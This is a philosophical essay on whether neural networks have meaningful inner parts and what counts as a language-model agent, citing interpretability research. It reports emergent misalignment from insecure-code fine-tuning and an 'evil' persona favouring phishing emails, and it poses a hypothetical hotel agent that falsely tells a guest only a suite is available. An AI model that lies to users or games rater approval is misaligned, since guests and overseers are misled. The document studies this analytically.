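Compiling Chalmers's thought log would require finding something inside the model to identify with each belief, and theories of conceptual role have the same requirement. Block could work out that the inner symbol \* means "and" because he assumed that it recurs in many inner sentences and has the same effects in all of them. If nothing in a network recurs like this, no part of the network can have a conceptual role.

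The vehicle was easy to find in the wheeled device, which stored a voltage, and in the worm, where a pair of neurons controlled avoidance. A layer of a language model holds thousands of numbers, which can be divided into parts in many ways.

### More features than neurons

In an artificial network, each neuron supplies one of the numbers in a layer. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied a possible explanation called *superposition*. A network can record more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction, meaning its own pattern of numbers across the layer.

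Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to record whether a text mentions rain, chess or tax:

| Topic mentioned | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 1 | 0 |
| chess | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| tax | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can check for chess by multiplying the first number by −0.5 and the second by 0.87, then adding the results. The total is 1 if the text mentions only chess, and −0.5 if it mentions only rain or only tax. If the text mentions two topics, their patterns add, and the same kind of check gives 0.5 for each topic mentioned and −1 for the other. If it mentions all three, the patterns cancel, and the two numbers are the same as if it had mentioned none. Superposition therefore works well only when few of the features occur together. Neither neuron in this example stands for a topic. The first, for instance, goes up for rain and down for both chess and tax.

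A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. Given a state x of the layer, it calculates a list of strengths, f, with one strength for each direction in a "dictionary". It then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds them up to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λS(f),

where S(f) is a penalty that favours using few directions at once. The researchers choose the weight λ and the length of the dictionary. They then try to interpret each direction by looking at the texts that activate it.

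Some researchers hoped that a long enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether these dictionaries are complete and whether their entries are indivisible. They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 entries, on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. The dictionary with 1,536 entries had 657 with no close counterpart in the dictionary with 768. Adding such entries to the shorter dictionary usually made its approximations more accurate, so the shorter dictionary had missed something. This result alone doesn't rule out that some longer dictionary contains the true features.

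Their other experiment is a bigger problem for that hope. They trained a further autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries, to see whether those directions were combinations of a smaller set. An entry for Albert Einstein combined directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's components, a language model picked the right entry from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. But the smaller set of directions accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the entries.

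Leask and colleagues explain how the penalty can produce combined entries. Suppose a network records three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, uses two to describe a blue square. A dictionary with an entry for each of the nine combinations uses only one, so the penalty favours it, even though both dictionaries can describe every state equally well. Whether the network "really" has a feature for blue squares is therefore partly a question about the penalty, which the researchers chose.

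### One state, two descriptions

An even simpler example shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on superposition or on any method of training. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, x₁ from a light sensor on a device's left side and x₂ from one on its right, and the device's speed is x₁ + x₂. We can describe the same layer by the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference d = x₁ − x₂. We can recover the original numbers from these, because x₁ = (s + d)/2 and x₂ = (s − d)/2.

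| x₁ | x₂ | s | d | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

In the original description, raising either x₁ or x₂ by 1 raises the speed by 1. In the other description, changing s changes the speed, but changing d does not.

Even the same number can have different roles. If we describe the layer by x₁ and s, the speed is s, so changing x₁ while holding s fixed doesn't change the speed, although changing x₁ while holding x₂ fixed does. An intervention on x₁ therefore has no definite effect until we say what else stays the same, and that depends on how we have divided up the rest of the layer.

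We would pick out x₁ and x₂ if we looked at the causes of the layer's state, because each comes from its own sensor, but s if we looked at its consequences. Neander and Millikan disagree about the frog in a similar way. A defender of functional consequence could choose s and ignore d, but only because the device does just one thing with the layer. If other parts of the device also used x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂, any two of the three combinations would determine the third, and we would have no reason to call one pair the real parts.

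### What the grouping of whole states can support

The equivalence test gives the same result in every description. The states (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) all produce a speed of 4, whether we record them as values of x₁ and x₂ or as values of s and d. This holds for any system, because renaming whole states doesn't change the responses that follow from them. An internalist can therefore say which whole states differ in meaning without first dividing the system into parts.

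This grouping is too fine to be much use for a language model. Two different passages will nearly always leave a model in inequivalent states, because some later input, such as a request to repeat the passage, would lead to different outputs. So we couldn't say that a model had the same belief about Dallas after reading a novel as after reading a recipe.

An internalist can get coarser groups by considering one question at a time. One group contains all the states from which the model would answer "Texas" if asked where Dallas is, and another contains all those from which it would answer "France" if asked where Paris is. A single state can belong to both groups, so it can have many contents without a separate part for each. These groups don't depend on how we describe the layer either, and the approach is close to Dennett's view of belief. But the groups don't show whether one belief led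 to another. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California and got "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", they learned about a step between the question and the answer that a list of questions and answers leaves out.

### Putnam's stone

Putnam argued in 1988, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality*, that inner steps may be too easy to find. He claimed that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. For example, suppose that a stone lies in the sun for six minutes, and take a set of traffic lights that changes every minute from red to green to amber and back to red:

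1. Light and gravity from its changing surroundings keep affecting the stone, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice.
2. Call the states it passes through in the six minutes s₁ to s₆, where each label covers one minute.
3. Define "red" as being in s₁ or s₄, "green" as being in s₂ or s₅, and "amber" as being in s₃ or s₆.
4. By these definitions, the stone goes through red, green, amber, red, green and amber.
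5. Given the surroundings, the laws of physics made each of these states follow from the one before.
6. So the stone implements the traffic lights, and similar definitions would make it implement any other automaton without inputs.

If the automaton has inputs and outputs, the physical system must reproduce them, but we can still choose how to define the states between them. Putnam concluded that anything with the right behaviour has every inner organisation compatible with that behaviour. If he is right, a defender of functional consequence gains nothing by counting a state's effects on other inner states.

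Chalmers replied in 1996 that implementing an automaton also depends on what would have happened in other conditions. If a cloud had covered the sun in the third minute, real traffic lights would still have gone from green to amber. The stone would have cooled, and nothing in Putnam's definitions ensures that it would have made the same change.

But Chalmers also showed that this requirement is not enough. Suppose the stone contains a clock that keeps going whatever the weather, and a dial that can start it in different states. We can then define the automaton's states in terms of the clock and the dial so that all the statements about what would have happened are true. For an automaton with inputs, a record of every input so far can replace the clock. We match each record to the inner state the automaton would be in after those inputs.

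He therefore added a requirement about structure. A complicated computation has states with several components, and each component must correspond to its own region of the physical system. The regions must affect one another as the computation specifies, for every combination of their values. Ten components with two values each have 1,024 combinations, and we have no reason to expect ten regions of a stone to respond correctly to all of them.

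This is a convincing answer about the stone, but it helps less with meaning in networks. If a computer stores x₁ and x₂ in separate places, Chalmers's requirement counts them as parts and excludes s and d, which have no places of their own. By the same standard, the parts of a language model are its individual neurons. Because of superposition, these usually aren't the parts that theories of content need.

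### Mappings that do the computing

Researchers who look for an algorithm inside a network often drop the requirement that each component of the algorithm have its own region. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines the consequences of dropping it. In one of the paper's tasks, a text introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model has to supply "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second.

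To test whether a model uses this algorithm, researchers train a reversible mapping that describes the model's state with a new set of numbers, much as s and d replace x₁ and x₂. They replace the numbers that are supposed to hold the inner variable with the corresponding numbers from a text of the other type, then convert the result back into a state of the model. The test succeeds if the model then names the other person, as the algorithm would.

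Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible mapping is allowed, a perfect one exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Every output can result from some state of each layer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
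- The network performs the task correctly.

The assumption that no information is lost has the same effect as the record of inputs in Chalmers's example. If every input leaves the layer in a different state, a complicated enough mapping can pair each state with what the algorithm would do with that input.

The experiments went further than the theorem, because such mappings also worked for networks that couldn't perform the task. The researchers used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With a flexible mapping, the swaps succeeded every time, even in untrained models with random weights. When the researchers allowed only linear mappings, which multiply the numbers by constants and add them up, the swaps almost always succeeded only in the fully trained model, and their success rate followed the model's own performance much more closely.

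Swaps made with the flexible mappings often failed when the test texts used names that had not appeared in the mapping's training. This supports the suspicion that the mapping itself had learned the task. One remedy is to accept only mappings that work on new cases, but this would not exclude all flexible mappings, because Sutter and colleagues also report some that worked on new examples.

### Many explanations of one small network

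Allowing only individual neurons as parts doesn't guarantee a single answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every *circuit*, meaning every part that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 that could each do the whole task alone.

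They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are true. The neuron computes "or" if we count activity above 0.3 as "true", but "and" if we set the threshold at 0.7. Each choice limits how we can interpret later neurons, but many combinations remain consistent. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

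Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms and looking for neurons whose activity matched the algorithms' steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

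Some of these explanations are compatible, since two circuits that can each do the task may both be at work in the full network. The interpretations of a single neuron as "and" and as "or" conflict more directly. The task was also extremely simple, with only four combinations of inputs, and a larger task should exclude more interpretations. The number of interpretations fell as the researchers trained networks to compute more gates at once, up to four, but it didn't clearly fall beyond that. Nobody has counted the interpretations of a whole language model, so we don't know how many would fit its far richer behaviour.

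### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks with the same behaviour can still differ internally in ways that don't depend on how a researcher chooses to describe them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that take the position of a point and give its colour. Run on every point, both produce the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose pictures they liked and a program made altered copies of the networks behind them. The other had the same layout but started with random weights, and the researchers trained it in the usual way to reproduce the picture.

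Because the input is just a position, the researchers could draw a picture of each neuron's activity too. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, while in the trained network it appears only in the output. Some neurons in the Picbreeder network also correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. Changing a single weight in that network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas in the trained network it distorted the picture with no recognisable pattern.

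Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation *fractured*, because it handles the same regularity separately in different places, and *entangled*, because changing one thing also changes unrelated things. They considered the objection that the trained network might look orderly in different coordinates. In one reply, they changed many weights at once in random directions, which doesn't favour any set of coordinates for the neurons. The Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways, but the trained network's skull did not. This is good evidence of a real difference, and the equivalence test can't detect it unless we count changing a weight as an input.

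It is less clear how common the problem is. The Picbreeder network was a rare find in a long search guided by human taste, and drawing a skull is a very small task. The researchers suspect that language models are fractured too. As a hint of this, they report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time for chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such errors are harder to find in larger models, though those models could still be fractured inside. If a model did use unrelated mechanisms to count birds and stationery, no single state would have the conceptual role of "nine", even if the model always counted correctly.

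### Symbolic structure in a language model

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, present evidence that some language models are much more orderly than this. If a model represented "cats chase dogs" by adding one vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. They therefore propose that the model's state is approximately a sum of pairs, each combining a vector for a word with a vector for its position, such as subject or object.

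To test this, they wrote the proposal as a formula and adjusted its vectors until its results were close to the states of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They then replaced states throughout the model with the formula's results, for six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. With the best choice of positions, accuracy fell by at most about 2.4 percentage points.

They also changed one pair at a time. When they replaced the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with an 8, the model usually answered −34 instead of −14. When they moved "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject, the model rewrote the sentence as if the input had been written that way. Across 31 types of change, the model gave the intended answer about 90 per cent of the time.

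Unlike the flexible mappings, such a formula can easily fail. For a small network that reversed lists of letters, a formula that counted positions only from the left gave a poor approximation, while one that counted from both ends was almost perfect. Another formula, fitted without any sentence in which "scientist" was the subject, still worked for such sentences, which a table of memorised combinations would have had no basis for handling.

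But McCoy and colleagues don't claim to have found the one structure that each network uses. They had to suggest the possible positions themselves, and a formula that counts from both ends can match one that counts from the left. The vectors aren't unique either. If we doubled the vector for every word and halved the vector for every position, the formula would give the same states.

The relations among whole states are more stable. According to the formula, subtracting the state for Q S T from the state for Q M Z and adding the state for V S T gives the state for V M Z. This remains true if we describe the states by other linear combinations of their numbers, such as s and d instead of x₁ and x₂. An internalist can therefore say that changing the first letter has a uniform effect, without deciding which vector is the letter. This uniform effect is much closer to the recurring parts that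 Block's theory needs than the grouping of states by their consequences was, although a non-linear description could hide the pattern.

### Choosing a description or doing without one

The results from GPT-OSS make it attractive to allow only linear descriptions, but an internalist needs a reason beyond tidy answers. One reason is that a layer usually begins by multiplying the numbers it receives by constants and adding them up, so a linear description captures what the next layer can pick up in one step. This applies Buzsáki's idea of a reader to artificial networks. Several layers together can also pick up non-linear patterns, so the restriction depends on how far downstream we place the reader. It also leaves some choice of description, because sparse autoencoders all use linear directions and their dictionaries still disagree.

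Another response is to accept that more than one description is correct. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend that researchers state which explanations fit their evidence equally well. They compare this situation to having two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. New kinds of intervention could exclude some explanations of a network in the same way. But in the "exclusive or" network, the researchers already knew every weight and could test every circuit, so new interventions don't seem likely to exclude the remaining explanations. As with "food" and "small dark moving thing" in the frog, there may be no further fact about which is right.

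This is tolerable if the competing descriptions agree about what we want to know. Researchers can predict that a certain change will turn the answer "Austin" into "Sacramento" whether they describe it as swapping one feature or several. It is harder to accept for Chalmers's thought log, because two descriptions might predict the same behaviour but list different beliefs.

Externalists, who appeal to surroundings or training, face the same difficulty. A causal link to coconuts can help explain what a state is about only if we have already picked out the state. Training rewards outputs, so it can't favour x₁ and x₂ over s and d when both descriptions give the same output.

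Brains may not have uniquely defined parts either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. Neurons in both halves of the brain's motor planning area were active during the wait. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, apparently with help from the other, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Each half could maintain the plan, so it would be arbitrary to call either one the plan's vehicle. The paper also cites evidence that researchers can still read information about a task from the prefrontal cortex when they leave out all the neurons that respond selectively to it.

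We have good reason not to require that a system have unique parts to mean anything, because these findings would then count against meaning in mice and probably in people. The findings don't show that networks have meaning. The two cases also differ, because an engineer could store s and d in the computer instead of x₁ and x₂ and adjust the next step to match without changing the device's behaviour, whereas nobody can redivide a mouse's brain cells in this way. But the cells' fixed boundaries don't tell us which groups of them carry a content.

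## Where an artificial agent begins and ends

A mouse's skin roughly settles what is inside the mouse, but software has no such obvious boundary. Internalism is a claim about internal duplicates, so we can't apply it until we know what a duplicate has to match. With language models, it is often unclear whether two copies are duplicates, or whether there are two agents at all. This makes them a less than ideal test of internalism, even though engineers copy software every day and philosophers had to invent duplicates of human beings.

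### Five candidates

A language model becomes an *agent* when another program runs it repeatedly, carries out the commands in its output and feeds the results back to it. Suppose a hotel uses one to handle bookings. At least five things could count as the agent:

- The *weights* are the numbers that training produced. They stay the same while the model is in use, so a guest's message can't leave them in one state rather than another. They determine what every state leads to, but on their own they make no distinctions between messages.
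- A *running process* is a particular set of chips using those weights for a particular period. Its states have consequences for every conversation that the chips are handling.
- A *conversation* is the processing of one exchange of text, whichever chips do it. The effects of a message on later replies fall inside it, but any effects on other conversations do not.
- A *character* is the pattern of traits and values that the replies present, such as a patient assistant's. It includes only the consequences that fit the pattern, such as apologising after a mistake, but it can include them wherever they occur.
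- The *whole arrangement* is the model together with its instructions, tools and stored notes. An effect can pass through a note and return a week later without leaving the system.

### Two conversations and a file

Suppose the same weights serve two conversations. In one, the model has instructions to handle hotel bookings and may keep notes in a file. In the other, it has instructions to help a student with chemistry and has no file.

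| What we count as the agent | Are the two duplicates? | Is the file inside? |
|---|---|---|
| weights | there is only one agent | no |
| running process | one agent if the same chips handle both, otherwise probably not duplicates | no |
| conversation | no, because the instructions produce different internal states | only what the model has already read |
| character | possibly the same character, if both present a helpful assistant | no |
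| whole arrangement | no | yes |

A more closely matched pair of cases shows what depends on the choice. The hotel conversation is the same word for word in both, but one file lists a regular guest's usual room as number 12 and the other lists it as number 30. The guest writes in, and in both cases the model replies "I'll book your usual room" before opening the file.

If the conversation is the agent, the two are duplicates. They would respond the same way to any further series of inputs, if we count the contents of a file as input. But "your usual room" seems to refer to a different room in each, so this is a small Twin Earth case. An internalist could reply that the phrase has one narrow content and two references, like the word "I". If the whole arrangement is the agent, the internalist needs no reply, because the files differ and so the two were never duplicates.

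Moving the boundary also dealt with the wheeled device's new sensor. In the hotel's case, people already draw both boundaries. Someone who tests the model alone treats the notes as more text, while the hotel counts them as part of the system it paid for, one that remembers its guests.

### What holds a conversation together

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which processes in language models belong to the same mind, if there are any minds there. The question arises even for someone who thinks a model's beliefs are a useful fiction, because that person still has to say whose beliefs they are.

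Few philosophers identify an artificial agent with a model's weights, because the same weights produce such varied behaviour that no single set of beliefs and desires would predict it. Few identify it with the running process either, because a company may handle one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, on chips that serve many other users at the same time.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users of a language model talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of the conversation. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts his comparison with an online shopping cart, which is real and keeps what you put in it even though many computers maintain it. The comparison is a good reason not to require that an agent run on a single piece of hardware, but it gives no reason to expect that the agent has a mind.

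Jonathan Birch thinks the impression of one continuing partner is an illusion, because little more than the transcript and the similarity of the weights connects each step of a model's processing to the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that he has overlooked how the model uses its earlier states. For each token, the model stores *keys*, which work like labels, and *values*, which hold information. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys and draws most on the values whose keys fit best. In Llama 3 70B, which is small by current standards, the 101st token can draw on 64,000 stored values, each made up of 128 numbers.

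Some of this information resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the model had begun the line and then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If the company had switched to a different model after the first two words, the new model would have received those words but not the stored states, and it might have planned to end on "habit" instead. Chalmers would say one *thread* continues through such a switch. Beckmann and Butlin think it is more plausible that one mind has replaced another.

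Their answer to Birch only partly succeeds. When a conversation moves to another computer running the same model, companies usually don't transfer the stored keys and values. The new computer recalculates them from the transcript, with almost identical results. So the transcript and the weights are enough to restore everything, as Birch's description suggests, even though the model uses much more than the transcript to get from one word to the next. A defender of functional consequence therefore has reason to treat the conversation as the system, since the recalculated state has the same consequences as the original, whichever computer produced it.

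### Persona vectors

A model's character can also change partway through a conversation, which makes it hard to describe the conversation as an agent with one set of aims. Beckmann and Butlin therefore look for what keeps a character steady. A *persona vector* is a direction in a network's activity that corresponds to a personality trait. Researchers can find one by comparing the model's states when they prompt it to show the trait and when they prompt it to suppress the trait. Adding the vector to the network's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

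These vectors help to explain why GPT-4o began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after Jan Betley and colleagues trained it further on 6,000 examples of insecure code. A version trained on secure code did not. Training on insecure code seems to have pushed the model along an "evil" direction. Beckmann and Butlin infer that the weights contained the routes to malicious answers before this training, and that the vector controls which routes are open.

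Lu and colleagues prompted three models to play 275 roles and averaged each model's internal states for each role. In one model, four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among the roles, while in another it took 19. The main direction separated roles such as teacher and librarian from roles such as demon and ghost. In one long conversation, a model gradually began to claim it was conscious, and its states drifted away from the assistant's end of this direction. The claims disappeared when the researchers kept its states from drifting.

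Beckmann and Butlin suggest that models tend to settle into a few regions, each with its own character. The helpful assistant is the clearest case, followed by the "evil" persona and perhaps the one that claims to be conscious, which Chalmers named Aura. This gives them two new candidates:

- On the *instance-persona view*, a mind is the part of a conversation during which one region is active. If the assistant turns into Aura, a second mind has replaced the first.
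- On the *model-persona view*, a mind is the set of mechanisms that produce a model's behaviour whenever a certain region is active. The same assistant could then be talking to the hotel guest and the chemistry student.

On both views, the agent has more consistent values than a whole conversation may have, so its behavior is easier to predict. But Beckmann and Butlin raise serious objections to each.

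They object that on the instance-persona view, Aura would begin its existence with access to the assistant's memories. We normally say that one person survives a drastic change of personality, as Phineas Gage did after an iron rod went through his brain. They also found that while a model was reading the user's messages, its position along the assistant direction hardly depended on the persona it had been using to reply, so the persona may be absent during those messages. They prefer to say that the persona remains, because the model is ready to return to it.

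A small experiment supports that answer. The experimenters took a conversation in which the model was behaving as Aura and altered the stored keys and values for its own past replies, without changing the text. When they asked ten times who it was, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original keys and values and a language model with the altered ones. The result also counts against Birch, because the text was the same in both cases.

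No memory connects one conversation to another, which is a problem for the model-persona view. If two users gave Aura conflicting news, the view implies that a single mind would believe both reports. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. But a person's earlier beliefs usually affect the later ones, whereas what the hotel guest writes has no effect on what the model tells the student. Anyone who explains meaning by consequences therefore has good reason to treat the two conversations as separate systems, even if their characters are similar.

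The model-persona view also depends on the space of personas having regions with real boundaries, and there is little evidence for these. Beckmann and Butlin know of only one study of the whole space, which used fairly small models, and they call their own experiments preliminary. They conclude that the conversation and their two new candidates should all be taken seriously.

The meaning of an internal state depends on whether we treat the persona or the model playing it as the agent. Oscar Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that is strongly active for tasks the current persona prefers. It responds to creative writing under the assistant persona and to writing phishing emails under an evil persona. The measurements are consistent with two readings. The state might mean "I like this" if the persona is the agent, or "this character likes this" if the agent is the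 model, just as a novelist can think a murderer likes killing without liking it themselves.

The boundary might even include the user. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that a chatbot's character emerges from the exchange between model and user, much as two people playing Dungeons & Dragons sustain their characters by keeping track of each other's thoughts. That seems right about how some characters develop, but if the exchange is the system, duplicating a chatbot exactly would require duplicating its user as well.

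### Recognising a character without finding an individual

People may recognise a character without any opinion about what entity has it. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) begins with users who read an unfamiliar passage and feel it is typical of Claude. Loi compares this to recognising David Gilmour's style in a guitar solo you have never heard. You don't need a theory of personal identity to do this, and a good imitator could fool you.

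Loi suggests that such judgments may reflect a real pattern in how the model chooses what matters in a question and develops its answer, provided people can recognise the pattern in new tasks without seeing the brand name or Claude's usual phrases. Nobody has tested this yet. If people can recognise it, researchers might then look for a persona vector that produces it.

Even if both searches succeeded, we still wouldn't know how many agents there are. A human parodist or a different company's model could reproduce the character, and a single conversation could continue after the character disappeared. Loi concludes that we can't simply treat the character as the thing that has it. An internalist has a further reason not to treat the character as the agent's inside, since a parodist and a language model can share a character but have almost nothing in common internally.

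He adds that the character may still be what users care about. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, some people objected to losing its warmth, and that loss mattered to them whether or not any individual had ceased to exist.

### Duplicates and extended minds

Choosing one of the candidates doesn't make "internal duplicate" precise. Cappelen and Dever ask whether two copies of a network are duplicates if they run on computers of different power. If the hotel's software gives the agent ten seconds to search for a room, the copy on the slower computer may find nothing. So speed can matter here, although Block ignored it when he compared people's conceptual roles. Cappelen and Dever also ask whether a database that a system regularly consults is inside or outside the system. The same question applies to the hotel's price list.

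A similar question arises for people. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook could be part of the mind of a man called Otto, who relies on it to remember things. They mentioned four features of the case:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what he finds there automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

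The hotel agent's file could easily have the first three features, if the software opens it at the start of every conversation and the model relies on it. The fourth is more doubtful, because we don't know whether a model consciously accepts anything, and a receptionist could add a line to the file that the model never wrote. Clark and Chalmers were not sure the fourth feature was necessary, and allowed that the answer could depend on the context in which we ask.

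Cappelen and Dever point out that this gives internalism two meanings. We can ask whether content depends only on what is inside the skull, and we can ask whether it depends only on what is inside the extended mind. Cappelen and Dever describe an internalist and an externalist answer to each question, which makes four positions. One pairing is impossible, because anything that depends only on the skull's contents also depends only on the larger system that includes them:

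| | Internalist about the extended mind | Externalist about the extended mind |
|---|---|---|
| Internalist about the skull | possible | impossible |
| Externalist about the skull | possible | possible |

The hotel example belongs in the bottom left-hand cell if the file is part of the agent's mind and settles which room the agent means. Cappelen and Dever go further and suggest that the experts who can tell elms from beeches might be part of Putnam's extended mind. Putnam would then be an internalist in the new sense, though they admit this stretches the word "internal" a long way. It stretches the word too far to help internalists, because if we can move the boundary outwards whenever something outside turns out to affect content, internalism can never be wrong, and we can no longer use it to draw conclusions about duplicates.

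### Success by whose standard?

Several theories of content explain error as a failure to bring about what a state is supposed to help achieve. For an artificial agent, we have to ask who determines what that is.

Cappelen and Dever describe a program that predicts which of a bank's borrowers will fail to repay. The programmers first train it to make as few mistakes as possible, and later to lose as little money as possible. Suppose the first version approves one bad loan, which costs £50,000, and the second approves six, which cost £1,000 each. The second version has made more mistakes if approval means "this customer will repay", but none if it means "this loan won't lose us much".

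Cappelen and Dever object to reading the meaning from whatever the programmers reward, because this confuses what a program detects with why it detects it. If the bank asked a human adviser how she chose loans, and she said she looked for ones that would be good for the bank, the bank would feel that she was hiding her method. On a theory like Millikan's, the meaning could still be the goal rather than the method, just as it is "food" rather than "small dark moving thing" for the frog.

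The hotel agent has more than one goal to choose from. Suppose its instructions tell it to play Gaston, a concierge who loves selling suites. A guest asks for the cheapest room for Friday. A single is available, but the agent replies that only the suite is left.

| Standard | What counts as success | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| the designers' purpose | accurate information for guests | failure |
| the training signal | a reply that human raters would approve | success, if the raters couldn't check the bookings |
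| the user's task | the cheapest room | failure |
| the character's aims | selling a suite | success |

The designers and the guest agree in this case, but they would disagree if the guest asked for another guest's room number. The standards also give different accounts of what went wrong. If Gaston's aims are the right standard, the agent may have represented the free room correctly and lied about it. If we judge the reply as a report to the guest, it was false. Researchers could look for an internal state that tracked the free room. Finding one would help them decide whether the agent had lied, but not which standard it was trying to meet.

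Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that the ability to succeed at a task belongs to an agent together with its context. In their example, a battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb when connected, but none can do it alone. Similarly, a model can't book a hotel room without the hotel's software. This is a good argument about where the ability lies, but it is less useful for drawing the agent's boundary, because the booking also depends on the electricity supply and the guest, and we wouldn't normally count either as part of the agent.

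### Bodies and colonies

An animal's body usually determines both where the agent ends and what counts as going well for it. The parts of a hare grow from one fertilised egg, share a blood supply and mostly die together. If the hare mistakes a fox for a bush, the body that contains the mistaken state suffers. Viability is therefore a reasonable measure of how well things are going for the hare, even if it doesn't cover everything a hare does. When the hotel agent gives away the wrong room, the guest suffers and perhaps the hotel does, but the weights are unharmed and the conversation may end a minute later regardless. Training, like natural selection, favours some states over others, but a company can stop training a model and run it for years with no further effect on its weights.

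The boundaries of an animal system are not always clear. A honeybee worker usually dies after stinging a mammal, but the sting may save the colony. Returning foragers perform a dance that guides other workers to food. If we treat a single bee as the system, the dance is an output whose main consequences lie outside it, but if we treat the colony as the system, the dance is an internal state and the bees that follow it are its consumers. Barack and Jaegle recommend judging an individual by how well it performs its role and how that helps its group, which suits worker bees better than hares.

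In slime moulds, the boundary of the individual changes over time. The cells live separately while food is plentiful. When it runs out, thousands of them gather into a single body that crawls away and forms spores. Some of the cells die forming the stalk that holds the spores up.

These cases show that an agent doesn't need a permanent boundary like a skin, so it would be unfair to require one of software. But biologists can still explain why bees sting. Workers seldom breed, so the habit was preserved through the colony's reproduction. That history also determines which failures matter to the explanation. The hotel agent's behaviour has several such explanations at once. Training made it produce replies that people approve of, and its instructions made it play Gaston, but neither selected for finding a cheap room on Friday.
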